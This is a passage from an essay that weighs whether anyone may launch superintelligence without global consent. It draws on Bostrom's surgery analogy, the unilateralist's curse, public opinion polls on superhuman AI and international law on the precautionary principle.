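One reply, made by Decker in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that people impose risks on each other all the time, as when a driver may run somebody over or a conversation may pass on the flu. Decker is right that imposing a risk is not always wrong. But a single drive exposes any pedestrian to far less than a 1% chance of death, and legislatures regulate driving through speed limits and insurance requirements. The comparison would help a developer who could show that the transition risk was similarly small, but nobody can show that at present.

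Most people also had no say over existing risks, such as those from nuclear arsenals and research on dangerous pathogens. If superintelligence would remove those dangers, anyone who blocks it also exposes others to risks they did not choose. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* stresses that no available path is free of risk, so people who argue from consent cannot assume that the status quo is acceptable. However, people who wait a year can still launch afterward, whereas they may be unable to reverse a launch.

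About 170,000 people die each day, so about 62 million would die during a year spent consulting the world. Some of them might have voted for a launch that would have saved them, and they would have a serious complaint. But if safety research during that year cut transition risk from 20% to 18%, as in the running example, it would save an expected 164 million lives. If it cut the risk by only 1% of its level, from 20% to 19.8%, it would save about 16 million, fewer than would die during the consultation. This possibility is a reason to consult people quickly and to continue safety research in the meantime.

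A more practical objection is that no existing institution asks the whole world. Governments negotiate treaties on behalf of their citizens, many of whom cannot vote them out. The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote, so China and India, with over a third of the world's people, have two votes out of 193. But researchers already consult people on a nearly global scale. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries with 63% of the world's population, in 36 languages. Focaldata's *Public support for principles of international cooperation across 34 countries* (2026) reached 35,339 people in about two weeks. Organizers could use similar methods to choose a representative assembly, which would question experts for months and then vote. Getting governments and companies to obey the result would be much harder.

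### What the surgery analogy leaves out

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient decides about his own body, but someone building superintelligence is more like the surgeon. A surgeon normally may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however favourable the operation's expected value.

Surgeons operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and would die before anyone could ask, because they presume the patient would agree. A developer could not easily argue that humanity is in a similar emergency, because people are awake and able to answer, and the background risk would have to be very high to leave no time to ask them.

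The analogy also fails in a way that helps the developer. If one patient refuses surgery, only that patient goes untreated. The decision to build superintelligence is more like that of a surgeon who must operate on everyone in a ward or no one. Some patients are dying and beg for the operation, while others are healthy and refuse. Either choice goes against some patients' wishes, so individual consent cannot settle the matter and the patients need a fair way of deciding together. Häggström's demand for a majority therefore makes more sense than a demand for unanimity would.

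A surgeon should not decide for the patient whether an operation is worth the risk, especially if the surgeon would become rich and famous if it succeeded. Bostrom acknowledges that some people may want to launch superintelligence early for glory, profit or influence. He also notes that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, for example because they misjudge how dangerous AI is. That is a good reason to inform people before asking them, but they must still be asked, just as a doctor still needs consent from a badly informed patient.

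### Shared risks and unequal benefits

A failed launch could kill everyone, while a successful one might mainly benefit the developer's owners and home country. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions this possibility but treats it as out of scope. Many Americans already expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026).

The survival argument is less vulnerable to this objection than the argument from benefits, because protection from extinction is much harder to restrict to shareholders than longer life or wealth. For someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, a launch that only removed Ord's background risk of 0.077% a year would add about seven months to life expectancy. If that person cared only about living longer, they should accept a transition risk of at most 1.5%. The limit rises to 97% for someone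 who would also get Bostrom's 1,400 years. A shareholder in California who would get those extra years and a farmer in Malawi who would not could therefore agree on every fact but disagree about whether to launch.

Developers could not afford to compensate everyone before the launch, and if it failed, there might be nobody left to compensate afterwards. If every country valued lives as highly, relative to income, as American policymakers do, compensating humanity for a 1% transition risk would cost more than the world produces in a year.

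Shared ownership is more realistic. For example, a fund belonging equally to everyone alive could hold a large stake in any company that launched superintelligence. Governments would need to set up the fund before they knew who would build superintelligence first, as with any agreement to share power. The fund would also need some control over the system, because whoever commanded a superintelligence could stop paying into it. The first country to build one might also prevent others from building their own, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits who may have nuclear weapons.

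Even a fair share would not amount to consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a friend's savings without asking has still taken the money, even if the friend gets half the prize. But a fair share would give people a better reason to agree if they were asked.

### How the most optimistic developer decides

Suppose launching a superintelligent AI would be a mistake, and each developer able to launch one has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If N developers judge independently, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 10% for one developer, 41% for five and 65% for ten. In practice, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. If five developers instead followed a majority vote, they would wrongly launch less than 1% of the time.

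Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, the problem arises even though every actor wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If a project's net harm is as large as the typical error in judging its value, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead is about 50%. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

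The history of AI companies fits the pattern. As Häggström recounts it, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. People who distrusted DeepMind founded OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have been sincere, but each new company was one more that might eventually launch a superintelligence.

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If a launch would be good and each of five actors has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. With billions of vetoes, somebody would certainly object to even an excellent plan. So even people who don't mind slowing technological progress have a reason to reject a unanimity requirement.

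Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share their evidence, or each can become more cautious. In one version of the model, where four actors decide separately, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error. Actors can also defer to the law or hold a vote. National law is not enough for a technology with worldwide effects, because the most optimistic country will then decide. A vote among developers is not ideal either, since it leaves out everyone who thought superintelligence too dangerous to develop. Bostrom and colleagues mention, but do not endorse, giving a vote to everyone a project would affect, which is close to Häggström's proposal.

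The calculation assumes that developers err independently. But developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their errors probably overlap. This overlap weakens the curse but also makes voting less useful, because a majority may share the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters have sometimes done a great deal of good, as Daniel Ellsberg did by leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. But a leak is much less dangerous than a launch that could kill everyone.

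### What polls show about consent

The best-documented poll on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the source of the 64% figure that the Future of Life Institute cites. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. In a newer poll by the same firm, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

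Other pollsters asked about AI more generally. The table includes results from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the AP-NORC poll described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
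|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible; 16% ambiguous |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | What American companies should do about powerful AI | 30% stop until someone can evaluate its safety; 47% slow down |
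| AP-NORC, October 2026, in Ortutay and Sanders | US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI development | 63% too fast; 19% about right; 2% too slow; 16% not sure |

The 64% who reject superhuman AI under present conditions consist of the 30% who think nobody should ever develop it and the 34% who would allow it once it was safe and controllable. Half of the sample could therefore accept superintelligence under some conditions, counting the 16% who already favour development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Bryson Gillette asked different groups different questions in its two polls, so the fall from 64% to 58% between them does not show that opposition is weakening.

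Some of these opinions are loosely held. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach in the 2025 poll, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the results as a clear mandate for caution, which the institute campaigns for. But Quinnipiac, which is independent of the institute, found that 86% of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development.

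The 2025 poll asked people to rate six possible benefits of superhuman AI, but these did not include protection against other threats to humanity, so the poll did not test the survival argument. It also did not ask how much transition risk people would accept. It did ask about ending disease, ageing and death, the benefit that matters most in Bostrom's calculations, which 58% thought was a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 22% thought was a bad one.

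American opinion also doesn't represent the world's. The Star's *Study* (2025) reports that more than six in ten people in developing countries believed AI systems serve society's best interests, and that trust was especially high in China, at 83%. In many of the 30 countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025. A survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reported by GZERO Media (2026), found that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. These questions were about AI in general, and someone who trusts a translation app may still oppose superintelligence. But a worldwide vote could differ considerably from an American one.

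American polls show that a developer has no right to presume consent. Respondents to the 2025 poll most often wanted international scientific organizations and national regulators to decide, with technology companies in fourth place. Quinnipiac found that 74% of its respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But answering a poll is not the same as giving consent, just as leading in the polls is not the same as being elected. A respondent may have thought about the question for only a minute, and cannot stop a launch by answering no, so even 80% support would not authorize one.

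### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI development because AI might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how likely that is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious and irreversible harm. It developed mainly in environmental law, but they think it is now a general principle that covers any existential risk. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

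If they are right, a government cannot leave the decision to a company on the grounds that the science is unsettled. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle means in law. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified it but maintains that its duties do not extend to people abroad. That is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a launch that endangered everyone would also endanger Americans at home.

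Enforcement is a bigger problem. No international court can order a great power to shut down a laboratory against its will. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, does not specifically address extinction. The EU's newer rules on loss of control fill part of this gap, but only for models on the European market.

The precautionary principle also applies to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, which are uncertain and potentially irreversible too. A defender of the survival argument could therefore claim that precaution requires building whatever would prevent them. Druzin and colleagues' conclusion does not rule this out, since a state might fulfil a duty to regulate by setting strict conditions for a launch and then allowing one.
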